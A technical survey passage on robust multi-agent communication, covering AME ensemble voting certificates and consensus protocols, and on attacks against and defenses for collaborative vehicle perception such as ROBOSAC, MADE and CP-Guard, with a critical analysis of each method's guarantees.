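A k-sample is a subset of $k$ of the messages that a receiver got in one time step. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. Blue gets eight messages in FoodCollector, so for $k=2$ it can form $\binom{8}{2}=28$ pairs. AME works as follows:

1. The designer trains a base policy in a simulator without attacks. At each step, the agent draws one k-sample at random and chooses an action from this sample and its own history. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can do this training.
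2. At execution, the agent forms every possible k-sample of the messages it has received.
3. It runs the base policy on each k-sample, which gives one action per sample.
4. If the actions are discrete, such as FoodCollector's compass directions, the agent takes the action with the most votes. If an action is a list of numbers, such as an acceleration in two dimensions, the agent takes the median of each number separately.

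The ensemble policy is the rule that produces this final action. For discrete actions, it is

$$\tilde\pi(\tau,m)=\arg\max_a \sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi(\tau,m_S)=a\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the base policy, $\tau$ the agent's history, and $m_S$ the messages in k-sample $S$. The sum counts the votes for action $a$.

Training takes no more computation than usual because there is only one network. At execution, Blue runs that network 28 times per step. The designer doesn't need examples of attacks, but the messages must all have the same format, since the base policy has to accept any $k$ of them.

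### Why 14 votes are enough

A k-sample is clean if all its messages are honest and contaminated if at least one is corrupted. If $C=2$, six of Blue's eight messages are honest, so $\binom{6}{2}=15$ pairs are clean and the other 13 are contaminated. One of the 13 contains both corrupted messages, and each of the other 12 contains one corrupted and one honest message.

Blue does not know which pairs are clean. But if an action gets 14 votes, at least one of them must come from a clean pair, because there are only 13 contaminated ones. In general, the winning number of votes $u_{\max}$ has to satisfy

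$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

Sun and colleagues prove that, in this case, the base policy could have taken the chosen action without an attack. Blue can check this at every step by counting votes.

An attacker might still prevent any action from reaching 14 votes. If at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs vote for north, north is certain to reach the threshold. If only 13 do, the attacker may be able to make all the contaminated pairs vote for something else, and Blue then has no certificate for that step. For the certificate to hold against every attack, the clean samples must therefore outnumber the contaminated ones:

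$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This inequality is necessary but not sufficient for discrete actions, because the clean samples must also agree.

The calculation assumes that the attacker controls every contaminated vote. But 12 of the 13 contaminated pairs also contain an honest message, so the base policy may still vote for a good action on some of them.

### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the second inequality alone is enough. If more than half of the proposed values come from clean samples, the median lies between the smallest and largest clean values. With $k=2$, 15 of Blue's 28 pairs are clean, so the condition holds. With $k=3$, only 20 of the 56 triples are clean, and the 36 contaminated ones could move the median anywhere.

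When $k=1$, each sample is a single message, so the condition always holds if fewer than half of the messages are corrupted. For any larger $k$, the designer has to check it.

The guarantee is that each coordinate of the action lies within the range of the clean proposals. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose clean samples suggest 40 or 50 mph, so 45 mph is also safe. But they acknowledge that an action between two good ones can be dangerous. Suppose Blue is heading for the obstacle. Eight clean pairs propose a sideways acceleration of −0.01, to pass on the left, and the other seven propose +0.01, to pass on the right. If all 13 contaminated pairs propose 0, the median of the 28 values is 0, so Blue goes straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

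### A certified action can still be a bad one

For discrete actions, a single clean pair that supports the wrong action can be enough to certify it. Suppose 13 clean pairs vote for north, where the food is, and the other two vote for west because neither contains a message about the food. If the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote for west, west wins by 15 votes to 13. The attacker decided this result, but Blue's action is still certified because west received more than 13 votes.

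If all 15 clean pairs vote for north, the attacker cannot change the action. If even one of them votes for west, the attacker may be able to force a 14–14 tie. The certificate therefore rules out actions that no clean pair votes for, but it doesn't ensure that the agent takes the action most clean pairs vote for. How useful the certificate is depends on how well the base policy performs with only two messages.

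### The origin in image classification

AME adapts randomized ablation, a defense for image classifiers. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) considers an attacker who can change a few pixels in any way. The classifier keeps $k$ random pixels, marks the rest as missing and assigns a label. It repeats this with thousands of random selections and outputs the most frequent label.

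Let $p_i$ be the share of all possible selections that lead to label $i$. If the attacker changes at most $\rho$ of an image's $d$ pixels, $p_i$ can change by at most

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain none of the $\rho$ pixels. The classifier gets the same input for these selections before and after the attack, so their labels cannot change. Only the remaining selections, a share $\Delta$, can change label. If $p_i-\Delta>\frac12$, label $i$ keeps its majority and the attack fails.

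This guarantee is stronger than AME's because the attack cannot change the output. For Blue, with $d=8$, $\rho=2$ and $k=2$, $\Delta$ is 13/28, so an action would need all 28 votes before the attack. AME requires only 14 votes, but it guarantees less about the action.

Levine and Feizi's results show how $k$ affects accuracy. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The median certified change in the table is the number of altered pixels that the classifier provably withstands on at least half of the test images.

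| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | None |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

An ordinary network reached 99.1%, so keeping 45 pixels lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, accuracy fell much more, from 93.0% without the defense to 78.3% with 75 pixels kept. The median certified change at that setting was seven pixels.

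The method does well on MNIST because 45 scattered pixels are usually enough to recognize a digit. The information from eight teammates may overlap much less, so the image results don't show how much worse a team would perform by acting on two messages at a time.

### What the return bounds guarantee

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues also derive a lower bound on an episode's return under attack. If every action is certified, the base policy could have taken each one after drawing a suitable clean k-sample. Provided that the other agents' policies stay the same, the whole episode could therefore have happened without an attack, so the ensemble's return can be no lower than the base policy's worst possible return without an attack.

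That worst case includes extreme bad luck. If Red is the only agent that has seen the blue food, a base policy that draws one pair per step could miss Red's message in all 200 steps. The chance of this is $0.75^{200}$, or about $10^{-25}$, but the bound must include it. An agent that never finds its food loses 100 points even if it avoids the poison, so the guaranteed return in FoodCollector may be no better than that.

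Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the worst return by running the base policy during training. But a limited number of runs will almost certainly not include the worst case, so the estimate will usually be too high to serve as a guarantee.

For continuous actions, the ensemble can take an action that the base policy would never have chosen. The bound therefore depends on how much the actions within the clean range can differ in their effects:

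- $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two such actions.
- $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest difference in the probabilities of the next states, added up over all states.

If $V_{\max}$ is the largest size that a return can have and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, an attack can lower the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

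compared with the base policy without an attack. The numerator limits the harm from one step, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the discounted harm from all future steps.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}=100$ and both differences equal to 0.01, the allowed loss is $(0.01+0.99)/0.01=100$. If returns range from 0 to 100, this bound is vacuous, because an attacker could destroy the entire return without exceeding it. Reducing $\varepsilon_P$ to 0.0001 lowers the allowed loss to about 2, which would be a useful guarantee.

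But such a small $\varepsilon_P$ is hard to achieve. Suppose a robot's acceleration determines its next position exactly. Two slightly different accelerations then always lead to different states, so $\varepsilon_P$ is 2, its maximum, even if the positions are only a millimeter apart. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula allows a loss of about 19,800. The bound is therefore useful only if the clean samples produce almost identical actions or the environment is random enough to hide their differences.

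Both $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ must also hold for every possible state. Sun and colleagues propose estimating them during training and possibly training the base policy to reduce them, but estimates from visited states could miss a larger difference in unvisited ones.

### Choosing the number of messages per vote

A larger $k$ gives each vote more information but also makes it more likely to include a false message. The table shows the effect for Blue when $C=2$:

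| $k$ | All samples | Clean samples | Votes needed for a certificate | Clean majority | Samples that contain Red's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | Yes | 1 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 14 | Yes | 7 (25%) |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 37 | No | 21 (37.5%) |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 56 | No | 35 (50%) |

The last column shows how the defense can hurt Blue when only Red knows where the food is. Even if all eight senders are honest, only seven of the 28 pairs contain Red's message. The other 21 vote without it, and if they agree on another direction, Blue will ignore Red at every step. A base policy that drew one random pair per step would get Red's message a quarter of the time, so voting can be worse than not voting. If two agents knew where the food was, 13 pairs would include a message from at least one of them, one pair short of half. With three informed agents, 18 pairs would.

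Sun and colleagues recommend the largest $k$ that keeps clean samples in the majority. For Blue, that is 3 if $C=1$, 2 if $C=2$, and 1 if $C=3$. This limit barely grows with team size if the share of corrupted messages stays the same. With 10% of the messages corrupted, it is six messages per vote whether the agent has 100 teammates or 1,000. With 25% corrupted and 100 teammates, it is two.

The designer can also train several base policies with different values of $k$ and switch between them. Sun and colleagues suggest in the main text reducing $k$ when the team needs more robustness, but in an appendix they suggest increasing it if the winning action has too few votes. Votes based on larger samples may agree more often because each sample contains more information. However, if Blue switched from pairs to triples, the share of votes it needs would rise from 50% to 66%, and the attacker might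 be able to keep every action below that share, since only 20 of the 56 triples are clean.

### Using a random selection of the samples

An agent with 29 teammates and $k=5$ would have to run its base policy 118,755 times per step. To reduce this number, Sun and colleagues propose a version that draws $D$ of the k-samples at random and combines only those. The guarantee then holds only with some probability.

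If Blue draws one pair, it is clean with probability 15/28, or 53.6%. The chance that the pair is clean in every step falls to 0.2% after ten steps and is practically zero after 200. For continuous actions, the guarantee holds when more than half of the drawn samples are clean. The table shows this probability for one step:

| Pairs drawn | Probability that most are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% |
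| 2 | 27.8% |
| 3 | 55.6% |
| 15 | 65.7% |
| 25 | 86.1% |
| 26 | 72.2% |
| 27 or 28 | 100% |

Sun and colleagues write that the probability rises with the number of samples, but their formula shows that it can fall when the number goes from odd to even. With two samples, the median is the average of the two values, so one false value can move it anywhere. A designer should therefore draw an odd number. Even with 25 pairs, the chance of a clean majority in all 200 steps is about $10^{-13}$.

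For discrete actions, a random selection of pairs can sometimes give certainty. If Blue draws 14 different pairs and they all vote for the same action, at least one of them is clean, so Blue doesn't need to check the other 14.

The same decay affects randomized ablation. Levine and Feizi used 95% confidence for each image in their main tests. If an agent made 200 decisions at that confidence and the errors were independent, the chance that all the certificates were correct would be about 0.0035%. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to using the method for sequential decisions, which is why their main version uses every k-sample. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) also notes that randomized ablation's certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

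A designer can overcome the decay if clean samples have a large majority. Suppose an agent has 100 teammates, ten of them corrupted, and uses $k=3$. About 72.7% of the k-samples are clean. If the agent draws 101 at random, the chance that most are contaminated is less than one in a million per step, or below 0.02% over 200 steps. If it used $k=6$, the largest value the condition allows, only 52.2% of the samples would be clean, and a draw of 101 would have a clean majority about 67% of the time. The largest permitted $k$ is therefore a poor choice for an agent that cannot use every sample.

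### Removing suspects before the vote

Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a larger $k$ if it first removed some of the corrupted messages. To find them, it would run a base policy with $k=1$ on each message $j$ to get an action $a_j$. It would then calculate

$$\beta_j=\lVert a_j-\mathrm{Median}(a_1,a_2,\dots)\rVert_1,$$

which adds up the differences between $a_j$ and the median action in each coordinate. A message with a large $\beta_j$ favors an unusual action and may be corrupted.

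The test used two corrupted senders and six honest ones. The corrupted senders had larger values of $\beta_j$ on average over 20 episodes, but this doesn't show how often the method would identify the right message in a single step. An honest sender can also have a large value if it has information that no other sender has, so Blue might remove Red's message when it is the only one that helps.

Their example has 30 agents, so a receiver gets 29 messages, of which three are corrupted. The table shows what happens after a correct and an incorrect removal:

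| Situation | $k$ | Clean samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 5 | 55.4% | Holds |
| One corrupted message removed | 8 | 50.3% | Holds |
| One honest message removed | 8 | 34.8% | Lost |
| One honest message removed | 5 | 54.1% | Holds |

The guarantee at $k=8$ thus depends on the detector being right, which nobody has proved. A receiver that keeps $k=5$ retains its guarantee even if it removes an honest message, but each vote then gains no extra information. A smaller team can lose the guarantee even without raising $k$. If Blue expected two false messages and removed an honest one, only ten of the remaining 21 pairs would be clean, which is fewer than half.

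The larger $k$ is also impractical in this example because the receiver would have to run its policy on about 3.1 million samples per step. If it instead drew 1,001 of them at random, the chance that most were clean would be only about 57%, even after a correct removal.

### Experiments with up to three corrupted messages

Sun and colleagues used $k=2$ in three tasks. They trained each system five times and measured how one victim's reward changed when it received up to three corrupted messages per step.

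The FoodCollector experiments covered both discrete and continuous actions. A simple attacker filled its messages with random choices of 1 and −1, while a learned attacker used reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward.

In InventoryManager, 300 buyers each request one product from a randomly chosen distributor at every step. The distributors tell each other how many requests they received for each of the three products. The researchers tested a learned attacker and three simple ones. Suppose that a corrupted distributor's true figures are (16, 9, 5):

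- One attack rearranges them at random, for example to (9, 5, 16).
- Another swaps the most and least popular products, which gives (5, 9, 16).
- The third reflects each figure about the average of 10, which gives (4, 11, 15).

All these false reports keep the true total of 30, so a check of the total would not expose them.

The third task is the digit-recognition task described earlier. Each agent's patch covers 5 × 5 pixels of an MNIST image, and each learned message has 32 numbers. The agents move their patches for five steps and then combine their predictions.

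In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the ensemble's reward with one or two corrupted messages was close to its reward without an attack, even against the learned attacker. Undefended and adversarially trained agents lost much more reward. With three corrupted messages, the ensemble still did better than both, although in FoodCollector only ten of the 28 pairs were clean and the guarantee no longer applied.

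In the digit task, the ensemble remained accurate when random messages replaced six of the eight that each agent received, which left only one of the 28 pairs clean. Clean pairs were too few to form a majority, so the random messages must have done little to steer the votes. The result is weak evidence about what a deliberate attacker could do with six messages.

Sun and colleagues regard the learned attack as a worst case because the best possible attack is the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem. But training a neural network only approximates that solution, so a better attacker might do more damage. The certificate avoids this weakness, but it covers only which actions the attacker can cause, not how good those actions are.

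Tests with different values of $k$ confirmed the trade-off. In FoodCollector, a larger $k$ raised the reward without an attack and generally lowered it when two messages were corrupted. With $k=2$, the team did reasonably well in both cases. Larger values violated the median condition but still gave more robust agents than adversarial training did. Blue's counterpart in these tests earned a much higher reward than the undefended agents even when it used only one random pair per step, although this version has almost no guarantee over a whole episode.

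All three tasks suit a method based on consensus because the agents' information often overlaps. This may be why the ensemble did better in them than in Yu and colleagues' tests.

### When agents must act together

In *IBGP*, Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested AME on tasks where several agents have to act at the same moment. In Predator Prey, for example, a predator that attacks alone may die. They trained attackers to do as much damage as possible through messages and measured what share of its unattacked performance each team kept. They also tested Yu and colleagues' ADMAC defense and their own method, a consensus protocol.

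| Task | Honest agents | Attackers | Agents needed | AME | ADMAC | Consensus protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, one prey | 4 | 1 | 2 | 62.4 ± 20.4% | 25.6 ± 13.2% | 96.1 ± 5.4% |
| Predator Prey, two prey | 5 | 1 | 2 | 42.6 ± 13.0% | 14.0 ± 7.7% | 97.9 ± 2.9% |
| Predator Prey, four prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 79.3 ± 12.1% | Training failed | 100% |
| Predator Prey, one prey | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 54.1 ± 20.3% | 100% |
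| Hallway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6.3 ± 6.3% | 6.4 ± 4.8% | 96.7 ± 4.7% |
| Hallway | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13.1 ± 7.2% | 7.4 ± 10.4% | 100% |
| StarCraft, banelings | 4 | 1 | 3 | 92.9 ± 4.7% | 64.5 ± 13.6% | 98.4 ± 2.2% |
| StarCraft, zealots | 3 | 1 | 2 | Training failed | Training failed | 51.5 ± 2.6% |

AME kept more of its performance than ADMAC in five of the six tasks where both could be trained, and the two were level in the sixth. Yu and colleagues had found ADMAC better overall, but their attackers changed messages at random moments and were not trained to do the most damage. Mao and colleagues think ADMAC did poorly because its reliability estimator was trained on particular types of attack.

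AME did worst in Hallway, where the agents must reach their destination simultaneously. Mao and colleagues suggest that more than one action can win a majority, which gives the attacker a chance to interfere. For instance, if clean samples support both "go" and "wait", the attacker could send one agent messages that favor "go" and another messages that favor "wait". Each agent would then take an action that its own clean samples support, but they would arrive at different times. AME's certificate applies to each receiver separately, so it does not guarantee that the agents' actions will be coordinated.

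The consensus protocol addresses this problem directly. Suppose that a hunt needs at least $q$ honest agents and there are up to $t$ attackers. The agents decide as follows:

1. A shared random source chooses the number of rounds, which nobody learns until the last one.
2. Each agent that wants to hunt sends a proposal to all the others.
3. In each round, an agent renews its proposal only if it has counted at least $q+t$ proposals. Once it gives up, it cannot rejoin.
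4. After the last round, an agent that is still proposing joins the hunt if it counts at least $q$ proposals.

With $q=3$ and $t=1$, an agent needs four proposals to continue. If three honest agents want to hunt, the attacker can send a fourth proposal to only two of them, so that the third gives up. In the next round, the other two receive at most three proposals, including the attacker's, so they also give up. The attacker can therefore cause a failed hunt only by splitting the group in the last round, and it has to guess which round that is. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, its chance of success is at most 5%.

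Each new hunt may give the attacker another chance, so this guarantee also weakens over an episode. The protocol needs a trustworthy random source and several rounds of messages for each decision. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it works only when the agents have a specific target, such as a prey to catch. It could not determine which way Blue should go in FoodCollector, where the agents do not need to act together.

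*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), the first paper on CroMAC, criticizes AME's limit on the number of corrupted messages as too restrictive for complex tasks. CroMAC instead allows disturbances on every channel, within the limits described earlier. Researchers still use AME for comparison, most recently in Song and colleagues' tests of Herm.

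## Choosing trustworthy partners in shared vehicle perception

AME combines actions from every small group of messages. A connected vehicle can instead look for one group of partners it trusts and ignore the rest. This suits collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data to detect objects they cannot see alone. Detecting objects in shared data takes tens of milliseconds, so a vehicle can try only a few groups before its next sensor reading, but it can compare each group's result with its own view of the road.

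### Raw points, feature maps and boxes

Most of these systems use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. One neural network turns the cloud into a feature map, a grid of learned numbers laid over a bird's-eye view of the road. A second network turns the map into boxes around the objects it detects. Vehicles can share data at any of these stages:

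- In early fusion, they send the raw points, which preserves the most information but needs the most bandwidth.
- In intermediate fusion, they send feature maps. The receiver combines these with its own map and then detects objects. Most research uses this compromise.
- In late fusion, they send only the finished boxes, which needs little bandwidth but loses detail.

A feature map in one common system has 32 × 32 cells with 256 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers in total.

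Researchers compare boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two identical boxes are 4 meters long and one is 1 meter ahead of the other, they share 3 of the 5 meters they cover, so the IoU is 0.6.

### Adding or erasing a car

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, showed that one participating vehicle can make a car appear or disappear at a chosen place in another vehicle's view. The attacker signs its data with valid keys, so authentication does not stop it. Against intermediate fusion, the attack works as follows:

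1. The attacker alters its latest point cloud to add or hide a car and computes the resulting feature map.
2. It runs its own copy of the detector on this map and on the maps that other vehicles have just shared. It then changes its features in the direction that most raises or lowers the detector's confidence in a car at the target location. It alters only a square of 5 × 5 meters around the target.
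3. It moves the changes to the target's expected position in the next frame (the next full sensor reading) and sends the altered map with that frame.

The calculation takes 89 milliseconds on average. A typical LiDAR produces a frame every 100 milliseconds, so the false map arrives on time. The table gives the success rates in 300 simulated scenarios for each goal. Adding a car counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the target location, even slightly, and removing a car counted as a success if no box overlapped it.

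| Shared data | Adding a car | Removing a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Attempts to remove an object from the detections almost always failed when vehicles shared bounding boxes, because the attacker could leave out its own box but could not delete the ones honest vehicles sent. Sharing feature maps doesn't provide this protection, because the receiver merges the maps before it detects objects.

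The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at MCity, a test site in Michigan, and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one scenario, a false car made the driving software, Baidu Apollo, stop during a right turn. In another, the attack erased a car approaching from behind as the victim merged, and Apollo reported a collision.

### Searching for a clean group

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed a defense called ROBOSAC. They adapted it from random sample consensus, an older method that fits a model to small random samples of data until it finds one without outliers. The receiver proceeds as follows:

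1. It detects objects using only its own feature map.
2. It picks $s$ of its partners at random.
3. It combines their feature maps with its own and detects objects again.
4. It matches the boxes from the two results and measures how much they differ. If the difference is within a threshold, it accepts the group and uses the joint result.
5. Otherwise, it draws another group. After $N$ failures, it uses the result from its own sensors.

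Larger groups see more but are more likely to include an attacker, which is the trade-off that AME faces when choosing $k$.

To derive the number of trials, Li and colleagues assume that a share $\eta$ of the partners is corrupted. If each member of a group is honest with probability $1-\eta$, independently of the others, the whole group is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^s$. The chance that all $N$ groups contain an attacker is then $[1-(1-\eta)^s]^N$. For at least one clean group with probability $p$, the receiver needs

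$$N = \left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\big[1-(1-\eta)^s\big]}\right\rceil .$$

With one corrupted partner out of five and groups of three, $(1-\eta)^s$ is $0.8^3$, or 0.512, and the formula gives seven trials for $p=0.99$.

The members of a group are not independent, however, because the receiver cannot pick the same partner twice. Once it has picked an honest partner, a smaller share of the remaining ones is honest. The true chance of a clean group is

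$$\frac45\times\frac34\times\frac23 = \frac{\binom43}{\binom53} = \frac{4}{10}.$$

Seven independent draws therefore find at least one clean group with probability $1-0.6^7$, or 97.2%, and the receiver needs ten draws to reach 99%. If it never repeats a group, it is certain to find a clean one within seven draws, because only six of the ten groups contain the attacker.

The table compares the formula with exact counting for a receiver with five partners. The measured rate is the share of frames in which Li and colleagues' receiver reached agreement within the number of trials the formula gives.

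| Corrupted partners | Group size | Trials from the formula | Exact chance of success | Measured rate | Trials needed for certainty without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 97.2% | 100% | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 86.6% | 89% | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86.5% | 86% | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 94.2% | 97% | 10 |

The measured rates fit the exact counts well and are below the intended 99% in three of the four cases. By keeping a record of the groups it has tried, the receiver would avoid up to 17 trials with almost no added overhead.

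Even if the receiver is certain to draw a clean group eventually, robustness is not guaranteed. The receiver stops at the first group that passes the check, so an attack that changes the result only slightly can get a contaminated group accepted before the receiver reaches a clean one.

### Estimating how many partners are corrupted

The formula requires $\eta$, which a vehicle entering a new area doesn't know. Li and colleagues estimate it by testing progressively smaller groups of partners. With five partners, the receiver first tests all five together. If the joint result agrees with its own, it concludes that no partner is corrupted. Otherwise, it tries a group of four, then three, two and one.

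If a group of four fails and a group of three passes, there could be one or two attackers, because the group of four might have been an unlucky choice. The receiver therefore returns to the larger size in later attempts until it has used all the trials the formula allows. For groups of five, four, three, two and one, the limits are 1, 9, 19, 27 and 21 trials respectively.

In ten repetitions for each share of attackers, the average estimate was within 0.02 of the true share. With one attacker the receiver needed about eight trials in total, and with five it used all 77. At five trials per frame and five frames per second, 77 trials take about three seconds. Five partners form only 31 different groups, so a receiver that never tried the same group twice could finish in less than half that time. The method also assumes that the share of attackers stays fixed, which Li and colleagues acknowledge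 may not be true on the road.

### Accuracy and speed of ROBOSAC

The main tests used one scene of 100 frames from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, with six vehicles at the same intersection. The metric was average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the real object was at least 0.5. One of the five partners was corrupted, and ROBOSAC looked for groups of three.

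| Situation | AP |
|---|---|
| Five honest partners | 81.3 |
| Three honest partners | 78.0 |
| Attack, ROBOSAC with up to 7 trials | 77.3 |
| Attack, up to 3 trials | 74.8 |
| Attack, 1 trial | 69.8 |
| No partners | 63.5 |
| Attack, no defense | 39.7 |

Without a defense, the victim would have scored much higher alone. With seven trials, ROBOSAC kept 13.8 of the 17.8 points that five honest partners add, or about 78%. Most of the remaining loss came from using only three partners, which lowers the score by 3.3 points even if all three are honest. ROBOSAC also scored 74.5 against a second type of attack, while a detector trained only against the first type fell to 43.2.

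On a powerful graphics card, detection took 17 milliseconds with the vehicle's own data and 27 with a group's. V2X-Sim has five frames per second, or one every 200 milliseconds. Li and colleagues say that this allows seven trials, but one pass with the vehicle's own data and seven with a group's would take 206 milliseconds if they run one after another. A LiDAR that records ten frames per second leaves time for only three trials, and in their test three trials found a clean group in 77% of frames.

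The average case is faster because the receiver usually stops searching early. The receiver processed 14.2 frames per second when it had to search for trustworthy partners in every frame, and 36.8 when the partners stayed the same and it could remember which ones to trust. But remembering trusted partners helps an attacker that behaves honestly until the receiver has accepted it.

### Testing each partner separately

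*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each partner separately instead of searching for a clean group. For partner $i$, the receiver detects objects first alone and then with that partner's feature map, and calculates two measures.

The first is the match loss. The receiver pairs each of its own boxes with a box of the same class in the joint result. Each pair costs

$$\max(p_c-p'_c,\,0)+\phi\,(1-\mathrm{IoU}),$$

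where $p_c$ and $p'_c$ are the detector's confidence in the class before and after adding the partner, and $\phi$ sets the weight of a change in position. If a car's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and its box moves so that the IoU is 0.5, the cost with $\phi=1$ is 1.1.

The second measure uses an autoencoder trained on the differences that honest partners make to the receiver's feature map. A difference it reconstructs poorly is unusual.

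To turn either measure into a test, the receiver compares it with values from honest partners in the past:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of past values at least as large}}{1+\text{number of past values}}.$$

If 9 of 999 past values were at least as large as the current one, $\hat p$ is 0.01. With a target of at most 5% false alarms, the receiver excludes a partner if either of its two $\hat p$ values is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05.

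On V2X-Sim, MADE caught 59% of attackers that made very small changes and about 95% of those that made larger ones. It wrongly excluded 5.5% to 7.6% of honest partners. If the rate is 6.9% and errors are independent, a vehicle with three honest partners loses at least one of them in about 19% of frames.

Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers that know MADE judges partners one at a time and spread the damage among themselves. When two of the three partners were such attackers, MADE's AP was 53.8, compared with 57.4 for an ideal defender that removed exactly the corrupted partners. When all three were attackers, MADE's AP fell to 44.0, below the 49.6 that the ideal defender reached using only its own sensors.

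### When honest partners disagree

ROBOSAC and MADE both treat disagreement with the receiver's own view as a sign of an attack. But a partner is useful because it sees things the receiver cannot, and this also makes the joint result differ from the receiver's own.

Suppose a vehicle detects ten cars on its own, and honest partners reveal five more behind a truck. If it measures the difference between its own detections and the combined detections as one minus the average IoU, with unmatched boxes counting as 0, the difference is $1-10/15$, or 0.33. This exceeds the threshold of 0.3 that Li and colleagues used, so the vehicle rejects the partners when they are most useful. If an attacker adds one false car instead, the difference is $1-10/11$, or 0.09, and the vehicle accepts the false car.

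The attacks used to test ROBOSAC were designed to cause as many errors as possible, which made them much easier to notice than the targeted attacks by Zhang, Jin and colleagues. When that group reproduced an attack of the ROBOSAC kind, it added about 56 false boxes per frame, while their own attacks lowered the AP outside the target area by no more than 3.9 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might have effects too subtle for ROBOSAC's check to detect, although they knew of none at the time.

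MADE's match loss partly avoids the problem because it starts from the receiver's own boxes. It penalizes a partner heavily for making a known car vanish or move, but hardly at all for adding a new one. An honest partner can reveal hidden cars without much penalty, but an attacker can also add false ones, so detecting those depends on the autoencoder. Zhao and colleagues tested MADE against an attack designed to erase or displace objects that the victim had detected, so their results are weak evidence of how well it detects false cars.

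Their results also show how much these defenses lower AP when nobody attacks. The table gives the AP on V2X-Sim and on DAIR-V2X, a real-road dataset in which each car has one partner, a roadside sensor. The attack is the strongest they tested with one corrupted partner.

| Method | V2X-Sim, no attack | V2X-Sim, attack | DAIR-V2X, no attack | DAIR-V2X, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61.8 | 22.4 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
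| ROBOSAC | 59.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 42.8 |
| MADE | 61.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| MADE, match loss only | 61.9 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 59.0 |
| Own sensors only | 49.6 | 49.6 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

On V2X-Sim, MADE kept about 94% of the benefit of honest partners. On real roads, it kept only about a fifth, which suggests that it excluded the honest roadside sensor in most frames. ROBOSAC, also on real roads, lost none of the benefit when there was no attack, but under attack it did far worse than the car's own sensors alone.

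The autoencoder seems to have caused MADE's drop in performance, since the match loss alone kept 98% of the benefit. The autoencoder had only 3,811 training examples for the real roads, versus 23,700 for the simulation, and a roadside sensor also has a very different view from a car's. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that MADE came within 0.28 points of the ideal defender on DAIR-V2X. But once the ideal defender removes the only partner, it is as accurate as a car with no partners, which a designer could achieve by switching communication off.

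### Faster searches and checks on features

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lets a vehicle find honest partners without estimating how many are corrupted. The receiving vehicle makes a bird's-eye map that labels each area as road, vehicle, building and so on. It then splits its partners into two random groups and compares each group's joint map with its own. If the maps agree closely enough, it accepts everyone in the group. Otherwise, it splits the group again and repeats the test, until it has found all the attackers or has enough honest partners.

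With one attacker among eight partners, repeatedly halving the group takes six tests (two each for groups of four, two and one) instead of eight individual ones. With an attacker in every pair, it takes 14 tests, so splitting helps only when attackers are few. A large group containing an attacker could also pass because its honest members dilute a weak attack. Anyone reproducing CP-Guard should check its published code, because the paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold counts as agreement.

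*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) checks partners without running trial detections, which saves a lot of computation. The receiver subtracts each partner's aligned feature map from its own, and a trained classifier uses the difference to label the partner as malicious or not.

The researchers explain that an ordinary classifier does poorly here because traffic scenes change constantly, so honest feature maps vary widely and cause false alarms, and because carefully altered maps look almost the same as honest ones. They therefore train the classifier to group honest and malicious examples around two separate centers. They also had to create a dataset of attacks, CP-GuardBench, because existing datasets contained only honest vehicles. Like Xue and colleagues' message filter, the classifier may miss attacks unlike those it has seen.

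*CP-uniGuard* (2025) continues this line of work and assumes the attacker knows every network and communication protocol in the system. It still defines the attacker's aim as maximizing the receiver's overall error, not as changing one important object.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

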